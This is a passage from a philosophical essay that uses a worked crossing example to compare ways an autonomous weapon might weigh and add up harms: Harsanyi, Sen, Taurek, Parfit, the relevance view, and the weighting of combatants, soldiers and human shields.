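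Arrow discussed a more modest version, known as extended sympathy, in the same book in which he dismissed interpersonal comparisons. It consists of judgements such as "it is better to be A in this situation than B in that one". He read them as comparisons of levels only, so they support a rule that protects the worst-off person but not one that adds up losses. In the crossing example, a weapon that guards against the worst fate anyone might suffer needs only one such judgement, that it is worse to be killed than permanently injured. It would choose the smaller charge (C), since every other option might kill somebody. Like a count of expected deaths, it would ignore how many people the charge injured.

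### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem needs no imagined change of places. One premise is that both each person's good and the overall moral ranking follow expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. The other is a principle that *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* calls Ex-Ante Pareto. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. From these premises it follows that the moral ranking is a weighted sum of individual utilities. For P and Q, the rule would minimise

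*w*ₚ × (harm to P) + *w*_Q × (harm to Q)

This is striking because neither premise mentions adding. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Y wins with equal weights, while X wins with a weight of 1 for P and 4 for Q, so choosing weights raises the same problem as choosing units. Harsanyi acknowledged in his notes to the 1955 paper that value judgements could influence the relative weights, except where comparisons of utility have an objective basis. Someone who already has a common scale can use the theorem to defend adding, but the theorem doesn't provide that scale.

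### Giving everyone the same range

A programmer might try to set a common unit by giving everyone the same range, from 0 for no harm to 1 for that person's worst outcome. The weapon then adds up these fractions. Multiplying Q's original scale by four makes no difference, because Q's worst outcome is multiplied by four as well and the fractions stay the same.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as the worst outcome. If it is the worst result among the listed options, then adding an option that nobody would choose can change the decision:

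| Options on the list | Score of X | Score of Y | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y only | 1.5 | 1.5 | Tie |
| X, Y and an option costing P 4 and Q 10 | 1.1 | 0.7 | Y |
| X, Y and an option costing P 10 and Q 2 | 0.9 | 1.2 | X |

The extra option scores 2 in both cases and always loses, but it widens one person's range, which makes that person's other losses count for less. This violates Arrow's fourth condition. It would also let whoever writes the list of options influence the choice among them, perhaps without noticing.

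A fixed range, with full health at 0 and death at 1 for everyone, avoids this because the list of options no longer matters. Harsanyi's work on levels explains why two fixed points are enough. Suppose P and Q are equally well off in full health and equally badly off dead. Then death harms them equally, and everything else on P's scale can be compared with everything on Q's. However, the designer has assumed these two equalities without observing them.

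The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a moral objection to a version discussed by the philosopher Daniel Hausman, in which each person's range runs from his least to his most preferred alternative. If one man is satisfied with cheap food and another only with caviar, the method treats them as equally well off when each gets what he wants, which seems unfair to the modest man. Expensive tastes matter much less when the range runs from health to death. The remaining dispute is about people who have more or less to lose by dying, such as the young and the old, and many people want the range to be the same for everyone in such cases.

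### Partial comparability

Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that economists had concentrated on two extremes, in which welfare is either fully comparable between people or not comparable at all. In his example of a case between these extremes, we can be confident that the Emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, even though we cannot match one person's feelings exactly with another's. Sen also cited the philosopher Donald Davidson, who doubted that people could understand much about other minds without making some comparisons with their own.

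To make this idea exact, the designer sets a range of reasonable multipliers for Q's scale and accepts only the rankings that hold for every multiplier in that range. If the range is 0.5 to 1.5, Y does less harm than X, but if it is 0.5 to 4, the method gives no ranking.

Applying the method to the crossing shows that a small difference in how bad death is for different people can change which option is less harmful. Let *k* be how bad death is for the people at the bridge relative to the bystander. Striking now (A) still scores 1, but waiting for the bridge (B) scores 0.8*k*, so B is less harmful only if *k* is below 1.25. Anyone who thinks death might be 30% worse for the people at the bridge, because they are younger or happier, can no longer rank the two options.

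Sen argues that limited comparability is quite often enough for social decisions. It works well when the difference between gains and losses is large, as in his example of Nero, whose gain from burning Rome was smaller than the other Romans' total loss. When the difference is small, a committee can leave two policies unranked and continue its discussion, but a weapon that makes no decision holds fire by default, which is one of the options it was supposed to rank.

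### Urgency instead of felt welfare

All these proposals try to compare how well people's lives go by their own standards. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon questioned whether morality uses such a standard at all. In *Preference and urgency* (1975), he distinguished subjective standards, based solely on the preferences of the people affected, from objective ones, and argued that subjective standards give strongly counterintuitive answers about whose claims are most urgent. He also wrote that almost any theory of right needs some way to compare consequences for different people. So replacing a least-harm rule with a theory of rights would probably not avoid the problem of comparing harms.

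Suppose a man would rather lose a foot than see his family's shrine destroyed, and a strike will destroy either the shrine or a stranger's foot. If both men dread losing a foot equally, a weapon following a standard based on preferences would spare the shrine. Most people would save the foot, and they wouldn't change their minds on learning how devout the first man was. They seem to rank interests in a way that doesn't depend on how strongly a particular person feels.

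A weapon could use a public ranking of this kind without knowing what anyone thinks or feels. A government could publish the ranking, and lawyers and the people at risk could dispute it. It could also account for people's circumstances. Sen would judge people's advantage by their capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be, which depends partly on their surroundings. By that standard, losing a leg is a greater harm in a town with steep, unpaved streets than in one with lifts and buses.

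Scanlon conceded that the reasons for using an objective standard seem inconclusive and possibly circular. The reasoning would be circular if, for example, a foot matters more than a shrine because people have a stronger claim to their feet, and that claim is stronger because feet matter more. A society can still agree on the ranking, but people who value shrines differently, who in a war are often the civilians on the other side, may reasonably ask why they should accept it.

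### Comparisons a weapon can make

A weapon over a road cannot ask the people below which gambles they would accept. It has only its sensors and perhaps a few seconds, and its designers may know little about those people's society, a situation in which Harsanyi expected the largest errors. It therefore has to use weights that someone set in advance, with the same figure for the same injury whoever suffers it.

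Health researchers' scales already work this way. In the disability surveys, respondents judge which of two people is healthier, not which is happier, so the surveys are closer to Scanlon's objective standard than to a measure of satisfaction. Studies of what risk of death people would accept begin with personal preferences, but researchers then impose equality between people by setting full health and death at the same two points for everyone before averaging the answers.

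Counting every death as equal is therefore a moral convention. Robbins compared the assumption that people get equal satisfaction from equal incomes with the legal assumption that people in similar situations are equally responsible for their actions, which courts also make without measuring responsibility. There are good reasons for the convention in war. Any estimate of how much different people lose by dying would come from one side and would often concern the other side's civilians. The convention also stays in place if a study finds that some group suffers less, whereas an estimate would have to change. But a designer who relies on the convention can't present the machine's totals as more objective than those of an officer who counts deaths the same way.

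Some judgements don't need even this convention. If one attack would kill five people and another would kill the same five and five more, the second is worse for some people and better for nobody, so ranking the attacks doesn't require comparing harms between people. The convention is needed if the second attack would instead kill ten other people and spare the first five.

Death for one person, P, is worse than a bruise for another, Q, on almost any scale for comparing their harms. Suppose Q would refuse a one-in-a-million risk of death to avoid the bruise. The bruise is then less than a millionth as bad for Q as death would be. For it to outweigh P's death, Q's death would have to be more than a million times as bad as P's, and even the man in Robbins's example claimed only a factor of ten. P's death is also worse under extended sympathy and any plausible public ranking of urgency.

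One way to compare blindness with the loss of a home is to ask what risk of death each person would accept to avoid it. Suppose P would accept a 20% risk to keep his sight, and Q would accept a 5% risk to keep her house. If their deaths count equally, his blindness is four times as bad as her loss of the house. But if Q has small children and nobody to take them in, she might accept a 25% risk, which would make losing the house worse than blindness. The weapon can detect the house but not Q's family circumstances.

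Standard weights give different answers depending on which standard the designer picks. Health scales count the loss of a house only through any illness it causes, while a money scale counts the house's price. At the American figure of $14.2 million a life, one person's sight, valued at a fifth of a death, equals about 14 houses worth $200,000 each or 284 houses worth $10,000 each, so the homes of poor people hardly count. Imagining both losses doesn't settle the matter either, because people disagree about which they would rather face. A state could publish a ranking of sight and shelter and program its weapons to follow it, but the ranking would be a decision rather than a measurement. Even a ranking that everyone accepted would compare only one family's home with one person's sight. It wouldn't settle whether the weapon should add up the losses of all the families in a street and weigh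 the total against one person's sight.

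## Adding harms up across people

Even with an agreed scale for comparing harms between people, a weapon still needs a rule for combining several people's losses. The obvious rule is to add up the harms from each possible action and choose the action with the lowest total. Some philosophers deny that losses to different people can be added together at all, and others allow it only under certain conditions.

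### Taurek's drug

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, the philosopher John Taurek (1977) made the best-known case against letting numbers decide whom to save. He imagined owning a drug that six people need to stay alive. One person needs all of it, and the other five need a fifth each. Most people think the owner should normally save the five. If all six were strangers to him, Taurek would toss a coin to give each an even chance. He would do the same if the choice were between one person and fifty.

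His first argument has two premises:

1. If the drug belonged to David, he would do nothing wrong by using it to save himself.
2. If David may save himself, then anyone else who owns the drug and has no special obligation to the five may save David.

It follows that nobody has a general duty to save the five.

Derek Parfit rejected the second premise in his reply, *Innumerate Ethics* (1978). He argued that people may give priority to their own lives, but that this is only a permission to save oneself and does not extend to a third party who loses nothing either way. Taurek's principle also has a consequence that he accepted but few others would. If a man may save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, then a bystander may save one stranger's arm and let another stranger die, even when the bystander would lose nothing by saving the life.

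Taurek also argued that we may save a friend rather than five strangers. If merely liking someone could cancel a duty to save five lives, he reasoned, there was probably no such duty to begin with. Parfit replies that whether we may save the friend depends on how close we are to him. Perhaps we may not if he is only an acquaintance, but if we love him, we would suffer greatly from losing him, and that can excuse us from a duty when a mere preference could not.

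These two arguments matter little for a weapon, which has no life or friends of its own to protect. The third argument applies to it directly:

1. A duty to save the five would have to rest on their deaths being a worse outcome than David's.
2. The five deaths are worse for each of the five, but David's death is worse for David, and nobody suffers a loss five times as great as his.

Taurek concludes that neither outcome is simply worse, and that there is no reason to prefer saving five people rather than one. He would rescue five valuable objects from a fire rather than one, because together they are worth five times as much to him. But he cares about a person's loss because of what it means to that person, and no one suffers a migraine because many people each have a minor headache.

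Parfit agrees that nobody feels the total but thinks this doesn't matter. Fifty minor headaches can be worse for one woman than a single migraine, even though she never feels all fifty at once. He argues that suffering in different people can add up to more suffering, just as suffering at different times can. He also writes, "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." On this view, saving the larger number does not show unequal concern.

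This reply shows that a total of harm makes sense, but not that the option with the smallest total is always the right one. The woman who puts up with the headaches also escapes the migraine, whereas the bystander in option A gets no benefit in return for his death. Parfit himself mentions the possibility that the more urgent claim is not always the one that would prevent the worse outcome.

Taurek made an exception that might cover weapons. When a volcano erupts on an island, a Coast Guard captain may have a duty to sail to the end where more people need rescue, because the islanders own the ship together and could have agreed to that policy in advance. If nobody knows where they will be during an eruption, the policy gives everyone the best chance of rescue. The argument fails if a minority always lives at the southern end. Civilians under an enemy's weapon are worse placed than that minority,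 since they do not own the weapon and nobody asked for their agreement. Those who live beside a likely target, such as a bridge, also know in advance which group they will be in.

### Breaking ties

Scanlon and the philosopher Frances Kamm tried to justify saving the greater number without adding up losses. If we can save only one of two strangers, their claims balance, and tossing a coin is fair. If a third stranger could be saved along with one of them and we still toss the coin, we act exactly as we would if he were not there, and he can complain that his life made no difference. To give his claim the same force as everyone else's, we have to let it break the tie.

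*On limited aggregation* (Tomlin, 2017) reports that critics have accepted Scanlon's principle of giving each claim the same force but disputed his use of it here. One objection is that the second stranger's claim is no stronger than the claim of the one person on the other side. It decides the case only when combined with the first stranger's claim, so the argument still seems to add claims together.

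The method also works only when a harm on one side ties with a harm on the other. It can favour preventing five deaths over preventing one, but it gives no answer when the choice is between preventing one death and preventing the loss of six arms. Kamm also thought that some extra harms are too small to break a tie. If two people are dying and we can save only one, the fact that one rescue would also cure somebody's sore throat should not decide whom we save.

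A different compromise lets numbers count but gives a coin toss some moral value of its own. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* suggests that the toss may be right when the groups are nearly equal in size, as with 1,000,000 people and 1,000,001, because giving everyone a chance may then matter more than saving one extra life. This would not support Taurek's view, since it concedes that numbers count.

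Refusing to count the people harmed can make choices inconsistent, as *Don't Count on Taurek* argues. Someone who follows Taurek would toss a coin between saving David and saving Ann, and also between saving David and saving both Ann and Bob. That suggests that all three rescues are equally good. But saving both Ann and Bob is better than saving Ann alone, since it is better for Bob and worse for nobody.

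### Regan's two principles

Tom Regan, an American philosopher best known for defending animal rights, rejected totals but still wanted numbers to matter in some cases. *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) gives two principles for choosing which innocent individuals to harm when every option harms someone:

- If the harms to each individual are comparable, override the rights of the few rather than the many.
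- If harming the few would leave them worse off than any of the many would be, harm the many instead.

Regan's miniride principle and worse-off principle both include an exception for special considerations, such as promises. Under the miniride principle, killing one person is better than killing five because it overrides fewer equal rights. Under the worse-off principle, permanently injuring six people, or even six thousand, is better than killing one.

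The abrupt switch between the principles is a problem. Suppose that in one attack a man would lose both legs and a hand, and in another a thousand people would each lose both legs. If the harms are comparable, the weapon should injure the one man, but if the lost hand makes them non-comparable, it should injure the thousand. A small difference in one man's injuries then determines whether the number of victims decides the choice or is ignored. Parfit similarly notes that few would accept preventing the single greater harm when the harms to the many are only slightly smaller.

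### Priority to the worse off

A designer might instead minimise the largest harm that any one person suffers. This ignores numbers in the same way, as well as how people were doing beforehand. Parfit asks whether we should save one person with arthritis from going blind, or save any number of blind people from getting arthritis. Blindness is the larger harm, so this rule has us prevent it. Every one of the blind people then ends up with both conditions, whereas only one person would if we prevented the arthritis. Someone who cares about those who end up worst off has no reason to prefer preventing the blindness.

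A more moderate view, called prioritarianism, gives extra weight to people who are badly off without giving them absolute priority. For example, let *u* be a person's welfare, from 1 for full health to 0 for death, and let the moral value of that person's life be the square root of *u*. The weapon then minimises the total loss of this value. A permanent injury that lowers welfare from 1 to 0.8 reduces this value by 1 − √0.8, or about 0.106. Five such injuries equal one death if welfare losses are simply added, but between nine and ten are needed under the square-root formula.

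Prioritarianism does not specify how strong the priority should be. Using a fourth root would raise the number from nine to about 18, and a designer has no obvious way to show that 18 is better. Prioritarianism also still adds harms together, so under any such curve a large enough number of mild headaches outweighs a death. Some people think this is a mistake in the theory, while others think it is true.

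### The relevance view

Many people would save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one from death, but would not let anyone die to prevent minor pains, however many people had them. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, proposes a principle to explain both judgements. As Tomlin sets it out, it works like this:

1. Everyone whose welfare is at stake has a claim to help.
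2. Two claims compete if it is impossible to satisfy both.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person stands to gain, and the worse off she would otherwise be.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest claim competing with it.
5. Choose the option that satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

Being bedridden is close enough to death in severity that enough cases of it can outweigh a death. Headaches are too minor to count when a life is at stake, though they may still be added up against other minor harms.

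The second step causes a problem at the crossing. The bystander's claim does not compete with the claims of the people at the bridge, because the smaller charge would spare them all. The same is true of any two people in different groups, since a third option always spares both. Strictly read, the principle therefore does not apply to a weapon with several options. Tomlin found the same problem in hospital budgets, where any two patients can usually both be treated. One repair he considers is to compare every claim with the strongest claim under consideration, whether or not the two compete.

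### Inconsistent rankings

Tomlin's main objection concerns groups whose members face different harms. In his examples, severe impairment is relevant to death, and ten severe impairments outweigh one death. Mild impairment is relevant to severe impairment but not to death, and ten mild impairments outweigh one severe impairment.

A lifeboat crew can save either 100 people from mild impairment or ten from severe impairment. They set off towards the 100, then learn that someone in that group is also dying. If a claim's relevance depends on the strongest claim overall, the death makes the 100 mild impairments irrelevant. The crew must now compare one death with ten severe impairments, and under this rule they should turn around and save the ten.

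The same reasoning is disturbing in a weapon. Suppose strike X would mildly injure 100 people and strike Y would severely injure ten. The weapon chooses Y. Its sensors then detect one more person, whom strike X would kill, and the weapon switches to X.

Measuring each claim only against the claims on the other side avoids this result but leads to another. Suppose ten people facing severe impairment narrowly outweigh one dying person. Then one mildly impaired person joins the dying person's side, and a billion mildly impaired people join the other. The one person's claim counts because the strongest claim on the other side is a severe impairment, but the billion claims do not count because they are compared with a death. That one extra claim can then reverse the choice. Tomlin fears that no version of the rule can both treat equal claims equally and guarantee that adding a claim to a group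 never counts against it. He had been prepared to accept the relevance view until he found these cases.

Defenders of the view have replied to some objections, including the claim that adding a third group can change the choice between the first two. Voorhoeve and Kamm argue that letting a person die for the sake of mild impairments would disrespect her, so adding a dying person changes what the other options mean. Tomlin finds this convincing in cases with three groups but not in the lifeboat case, where turning around abandons the dying person. Mann defends the view against Tomlin's criticism in *The relevance view*, and Mann (2026) develops it further as a coherent middle ground between adding up all harms and adding up none.

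Joe Horton raised a related problem about making several choices. Using Tomlin's figures, suppose the rule saves 100 people from mild impairment rather than ten from severe impairment. In a separate choice, it saves one person from death rather than nine from severe impairment, because nine are not quite enough to outweigh a death. If the two choices are combined, the options are to save the 100 people and the one facing death, or to save all 19 facing severe impairment. The rule now saves the 19, because the death makes the mild impairments irrelevant and 19 severe impairments outweigh one death.

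Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that such arguments assume principles linking separate choices, and that we have reason to reject those principles anyway. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* accepts that this kind of reversal is unavoidable but denies that it is devastating. Perhaps a person can live with it, but it is awkward for a programmer because the software has to treat two strikes as one decision or two, and that technical choice could determine who gets hurt.

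### Each person's risk or the final outcome

Striking now is certain to kill the bystander, while waiting for the bridge gives each of eight people a 10% chance of dying. Philosophers call a view *ex ante* if it is based on what each person can expect before the act, and *ex post* if it is based on the outcomes people end up with.

Suppose a designer wants to minimise the largest burden on any one person. If burdens are measured by each person's risk of being killed, B is much better, because nobody on the bridge faces more than a 10% risk. But B would still be the better option under this rule if 10,000 people were on the bridge and a thousand deaths were expected. Minimising expected deaths would instead mean killing the bystander once more than ten people were on the bridge.

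If harms are judged by outcomes, a person killed at the bridge loses as much as the bystander would, and it matters whether the risks are linked. In the crossing example, either all eight people die or none do, so the chance that anyone dies is 10%. If each person's risk were independent, the chance of at least one death would be about 57%, but the expected number of deaths would still be 0.8. Counting expected deaths or comparing individual risks would miss this difference.

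Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* objects that *ex ante* views give moral weight to irrelevant information about who people are. Suppose a strike is certain to kill exactly one of the eight, but the weapon can't predict which one. Each person's risk is 12.5%, so nobody has a very strong complaint. If better sensors identify the victim in advance, her risk rises to 100% and the strike looks as bad as option A. The same woman dies in both cases, yet a developer could make the strike look more acceptable by fitting worse sensors.

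Judging by outcomes makes ordinary risks hard to justify. Air travel will almost certainly kill someone eventually, and if we may not add up other people's benefits, no single passenger's convenience can outweigh that death. Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live with. Steuwer considers it unhelpful to present the debate as a choice between prospects and outcomes.

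### Norcross's cycle

Small risks also create a problem for anyone who thinks that headaches can never outweigh a death. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, finds three judgements in ordinary moral thinking:

- One premature death is worse than any number of people having moderate headaches for a day.
- Five million people each having a moderate headache for a day is worse than each of them running a one-in-a-million risk of death.
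- Five million people each running that risk is worse than one person dying.

The third judgement seems reasonable because the expected number of deaths is five. But the three judgements form a circle in which the death is worse than the headaches, the headaches are worse than the risks, and the risks are worse than the death. If "worse than" is transitive, as "taller than" is, at least one judgement must be false. Norcross rejects the first and concludes that enough headaches can outweigh a death.

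In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) argues that enough mild headaches would be worse than one death. He starts from one death and claims that some large number of mutilations would be worse. Some larger number of slightly lesser injuries would be worse still, and so on through broken ankles and mild sprains to mild headaches. To stop the chain, an objector has to identify a harm so bad that one case is worse than any number of cases of the next harm down. Death is the most likely candidate, but Norcross doubts that anyone would seriously prefer the severe mutilation of everyone in the universe to a single death.

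The other response is to accept that "worse than" can be circular, so that A is worse than B, B is worse than C, and C is worse than A. Norcross illustrates the problem with a driver who must send a runaway trolley down one of three tracks, causing one death, a million broken legs or ten billion headaches. If each outcome is worse than one of the others, the driver has no acceptable choice. A weapon that compared two options at a time and kept the better one would still choose, but its choice would depend on the order in which it compared them.

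Someone who judges by individual risk can avoid the circle by rejecting the third judgement, since a one-in-a-million risk is a trivial burden compared with certain death. But this means accepting five expected deaths to prevent one.

### Weighted probabilities

Beckers and colleagues define harm causally, by comparing outcomes with a default level of well-being. They think there is no circle, because Norcross's examples involve two different risks. People treat a one-in-a-million chance as zero when the danger is familiar, as when five million people drive to buy headache pills, but they treat the same chance as larger than it is when the danger is new and frightening, as when poisonous gas threatens a city. This makes the driving seem better than the headaches and the gas seem worse than the death.

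Their formula replaces each probability with a weighted one. For one person, the weighted expected harm is

Σ *w*(*p*) × harm

where the sum runs over the possible situations, *p* is the probability of each, and the function *w* can raise or lower it. (This *w* has nothing to do with the weight of an injury.) In another of their examples, driving at 80% of the speed limit halves a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal crash, but most people still want a driverless car that drives at the limit. Setting *w* to zero for such tiny risks reproduces that preference.

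This explains well why people make Norcross's three judgements, but it is a weaker reason for acting on them, since the driving and the gas kill the same number of people on average. Beckers and colleagues mention that after the attacks of September 2001 many Americans drove instead of flying, and more of them died as a result. The researchers suspect that some underweighting is justified, because people accept certain risks as part of normal life. Civilians at a bridge have not accepted the risk of an air strike in that way.

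The formula's result also depends on how finely the programmer divides up the possibilities. If the function ignores any situation with a probability below 1%, and the model splits the 10% danger at the bridge into 20 situations of 0.5% each, according to wind and timing, then the total leaves out that danger. The programmer can avoid this by applying the weight to each person's overall chance of harm, as Heidari and colleagues did in earlier work on government policies.

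### A penalty for singling people out

Beckers and colleagues also want to avoid concentrating harm on an identifiable group. Their method adds up everyone's harm, then adds a fixed penalty, *α*, if the average harm to some protected group exceeds the average for the whole population by more than *β*. The modeller lists the protected groups in advance. These might be ethnic groups, the residents of a neighbourhood, or every set of five people or fewer. A single person can also count as a group.

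At the crossing, 20 people are at risk under at least one option: the bystander, eight people at the bridge, six people near the smaller charge and five townspeople. Striking now gives the bystander a harm of 1, while the average harm over all 20 is 0.05. With *β* at 0.5, the penalty applies only to A. The penalty reflects the common feeling that singling out a victim is worse than spreading a risk.

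However, the penalty is the same whether a group is slightly or far above the limit, and whether one protected group is affected or several. If every option harms some protected group disproportionately, they all receive the penalty and the weapon again compares only total harm. The result can also depend on who counts as the population, because including thousands of people who are in no danger lowers the average harm and makes the harm to every affected group larger by comparison.

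### What each rule picks at the crossing

The table counts a permanent injury as a fifth of a death. If it counted as a tenth, the injury would be exactly as bad for a person as a 10% risk of death, and some rules would tie. Everyone starts in full health, and the priority rule uses the square root. The relevance view compares each claim with the strongest one and ignores those less than a quarter as strong. The weighted version treats a 10% chance as 20% and a 30% chance as 35%. The group penalty is 1.

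Holding fire never has the best score, because every score includes the danger to the townspeople. Taurek's view has no score because it doesn't require any of the four options.

| Rule | A: strike now | B: bridge | C: smaller charge | D: hold fire | Picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected total | 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 | B |
| Smallest individual harm in the worst case (also Regan's worse-off principle) | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | C |
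| Smallest individual expected harm | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | B |
| Priority to the worse off, by outcomes | 1 | 0.8 | 0.63 | 1.5 | C |
| Priority to the worse off, by each person's chances | 1 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.82 | B |
| Relevance view, by outcomes | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.5 | C |
| Relevance view, by each person's chances | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | B and C tie |
| Total with weighted probabilities | 1 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.75 | A |
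| Total with group penalty | 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 | B |
| Total with weighted probabilities and group penalty | 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.75 | C |

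## Whose harm counts, and how much

The scores for the crossing have so far left out the two fighters in the vehicle. If the weapon counts their deaths like anyone else's, striking now scores 3 and striking at the bridge scores 2.8. The smaller charge still scores 6*w*, where *w* is the weight of a permanent injury, and holding fire still scores 1.5. The weapon then holds fire unless a permanent injury counts for less than a quarter of a death, in which case it uses the smaller charge.

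This is an odd order to give a weapon. The weapon would choose the bridge over holding fire only if the chance of the fighters killing five townspeople rose above 56%. A rule that counts everyone equally also protects attackers who outnumber their victims. If thirty soldiers were going to massacre a village of twenty, a weapon following the rule would let them pass.

A designer can avoid this by giving each person a weight and minimising the weighted total. For the bridge to score better than holding fire, each fighter's death has to count for less than 0.35 of a civilian's. The rule contains no basis for choosing such a number. The law bases the difference on a person's status, while much recent moral philosophy bases it on what the person has done.

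### Combatant status and liability

The law's proportionality test counts only harm to civilians and civilian objects, so harm to fighters has a weight of zero. Their deaths may even count as military advantage. Whether someone counts as a fighter depends mostly on membership in an armed force, regardless of whether the war is just. A sleeping army clerk is a lawful target, while a civilian who campaigned for the war is not, unless he takes a direct part in the fighting.

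The American philosopher Michael Walzer defended this arrangement in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He argued that soldiers on both sides are moral equals. In his view, they gain the right to kill and lose the right not to be killed, even while bathing or asleep, because they have become dangerous to one another.

Jeff McMahan, in *Killing in War* (2009), denied that posing a threat is enough to make someone liable to attack. A police officer who is about to shoot a gunman murdering office workers threatens him, but she does not lose her right to life. McMahan argued that people become liable to attack when they are morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm. Soldiers who defend their country against an invasion therefore keep their right not to be attacked, while most of the invaders lose it. Walzer replied that McMahan's account of individual responsibility would fit war only if war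 were a peacetime activity. Soldiers are often conscripts, and few of them can judge whether their government's cause is just.

McMahan accepts that the law should treat both sides alike for now, since each side would claim to be the just one. In *Handle With Care*, Eggert (2022) argues that this defence of the law does not extend to autonomous weapons. It is unfair to forbid frightened or deceived people to defend themselves, but a robot is not frightened or deceived and has no life to defend. She concludes that obeying the law of war is too low a standard for such weapons, and that we should ask whether they can spare people who have a moral right not to be harmed.

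The argument works best against treating a machine as if it were a soldier with excuses. It doesn't remove the other reason for the law's neutrality, which is that nobody agrees on who is in the right. An invading army would program its weapons to treat the defenders as liable. The weapon also sees much less than a theory of liability needs. Suppose one of the two fighters is a driver whom the other has forced at gunpoint to take him to the town. The driver is hardly responsible for the threat, so he should count fully or nearly so:

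| Option | Fighters count for nothing | Both fighters count fully | Only the coerced driver counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: strike now | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B: strike at the bridge | 0.8 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| C: smaller charge | 6*w* | 6*w* | 6*w* |
| D: hold fire | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Lowest score if *w* is above 0.25 | B | D | D |

One coerced man is enough to change the decision, and no sensor over a road can detect that he was coerced. Weighting harms by status is cruder, but a machine has some chance of recognising a military vehicle.

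### Risk to soldiers and risk to civilians

Armies can often make civilians safer by putting their own soldiers in more danger. Bohrer and Osiel (2013), in *Proportionality in Military Force at War's Multiple Levels*, find that international law is unclear on how far a state may go to protect its soldiers when doing so endangers civilians, and they describe three positions on the question.

The Israeli philosopher Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin, then a general, proposed a code of military ethics in 2005 that ranks the lives a state must protect. Civilians under the state's control come first, then its soldiers, then other civilians. They reason that a soldier is still a citizen with a right to life, so the state may risk that life only as far as its security and its civilians' security require. In their view, the state owes no similar duty to foreigners outside its control, although it must still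 limit harm to them as best it can.

Avishai Margalit and Walzer attacked this ranking in 2009, after Israel's war in Gaza. They argued that an army should take as much care around the other side's noncombatants as it would if they were its own citizens, a guideline Rocker (2009) quotes in *Bombing civilians*. They imagined Hezbollah holding Israeli civilians in a mixed area, and held that Israel may accept no more collateral damage when the civilians are foreign than it would accept in that case. *Three Problems with the "As-If" Thesis of Proportionality* criticises this test, which it traces to their essay. Kasher and Yadlin protested in The New York Review of Books that their critics had ignored the full version of their argument and ascribed to them views they did not hold. Margalit and Walzer told Avineri, Sternhell and colleagues that they were not asking states to give foreigners everything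 they give citizens, such as health care.

David Luban takes a third view, in which soldiers' and civilians' lives have equal value but protecting civilians should usually take priority in practice. Luban (2011), in *Risk Taking and Force Protection*, also considers whether a government may call low military casualties a necessity because voters would otherwise abandon the war. He objects that a country would then have less obligation to fight justly if it were less willing to fight.

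One of Bohrer and Osiel's cases shows how these views differ. A commander has to capture a town and can either bomb it or send soldiers from house to house. Suppose bombing would kill ten civilians and no soldiers, while the ground attack would kill two civilians and four soldiers. If a soldier's death counts as *s* civilian deaths, bombing scores 10 and the ground attack scores 2 + 4*s*, so bombing is less harmful only when *s* is above 2. Counting all deaths equally therefore favours the ground attack. A strict reading of Kasher and Yadlin's ranking favours bombing however many civilians would die for each soldier saved, at least until the strike becomes disproportionate. If the ground attack would kill twelve soldiers, equal counting also favours bombing, but Margalit and Walzer would still ask whether the commander would bomb the town if the ten civilians were his own citizens.

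Armies have moved between these positions. *Protecting civilians…or soldiers?* argues that in many cases American forces in Iraq transferred risk from soldiers to civilians. NATO reduced its reliance on air support in Afghanistan in 2009, and Bohrer and Osiel report that military casualties rose as a result. Some critics doubt that soldiers should bear most of the risk. *Preferring One's Own Civilians* challenges the view that they should, on the grounds that everyone is permitted to defend themselves. A letter in The New York Review of Books pointed out that most Israeli soldiers are conscripts or reservists, who have not chosen a dangerous occupation.

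An autonomous weapon can sometimes remove the conflict. If machines could search the town as carefully as soldiers, the ground attack would score 2 and nobody would have a reason to bomb. This may be the best argument for such weapons in the dispute, though it assumes the army would use them to take risks for civilians. The conflict returns when a weapon guards troops. If the fighters at the crossing were heading for a patrol of five soldiers from the weapon's own side instead of the town, holding fire would score 1.5*s*, and the weapon would choose it over the bridge only if *s* were below 0.53.

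Bohrer and Osiel think each of the three positions is right at only one of three levels of decision (the whole war, a military operation or a single engagement). If they are right, a programmer can't take one value of *s* from this debate and use it for every mission.

### Human shields

Fighters sometimes force civilians to stand near a target as human shields, and sometimes civilians choose to stand there. Forced shields keep their civilian status, and they keep all their moral rights because they have done nothing to lose them. Additional Protocol I forbids using civilians as shields and adds that one side's violation does not release the other from its duties towards civilians. The British military manual nevertheless lets commanders consider the enemy's unlawful conduct when they judge whether the harm is proportionate. A programmer might implement this by giving the shields' lives less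 weight, but that would penalise hostages for what their captors did.

Voluntary human shields are harder to classify. Some lawyers hold that they take a direct part in the fighting and so lose their protection. The ICRC's 2009 guidance separates people who physically block soldiers from people whose presence only makes an attack legally harder to justify. People in the second group remain civilians, and most volunteers at the target of an air strike would belong to it. Morally, a volunteer has accepted a risk and may be helping to protect a threat, so harm to her could count for less, though still for something. Her reasons may matter too, since guarding a power station that supplies a hospital doesn't protect a threat in the way that guarding a rocket launcher does.

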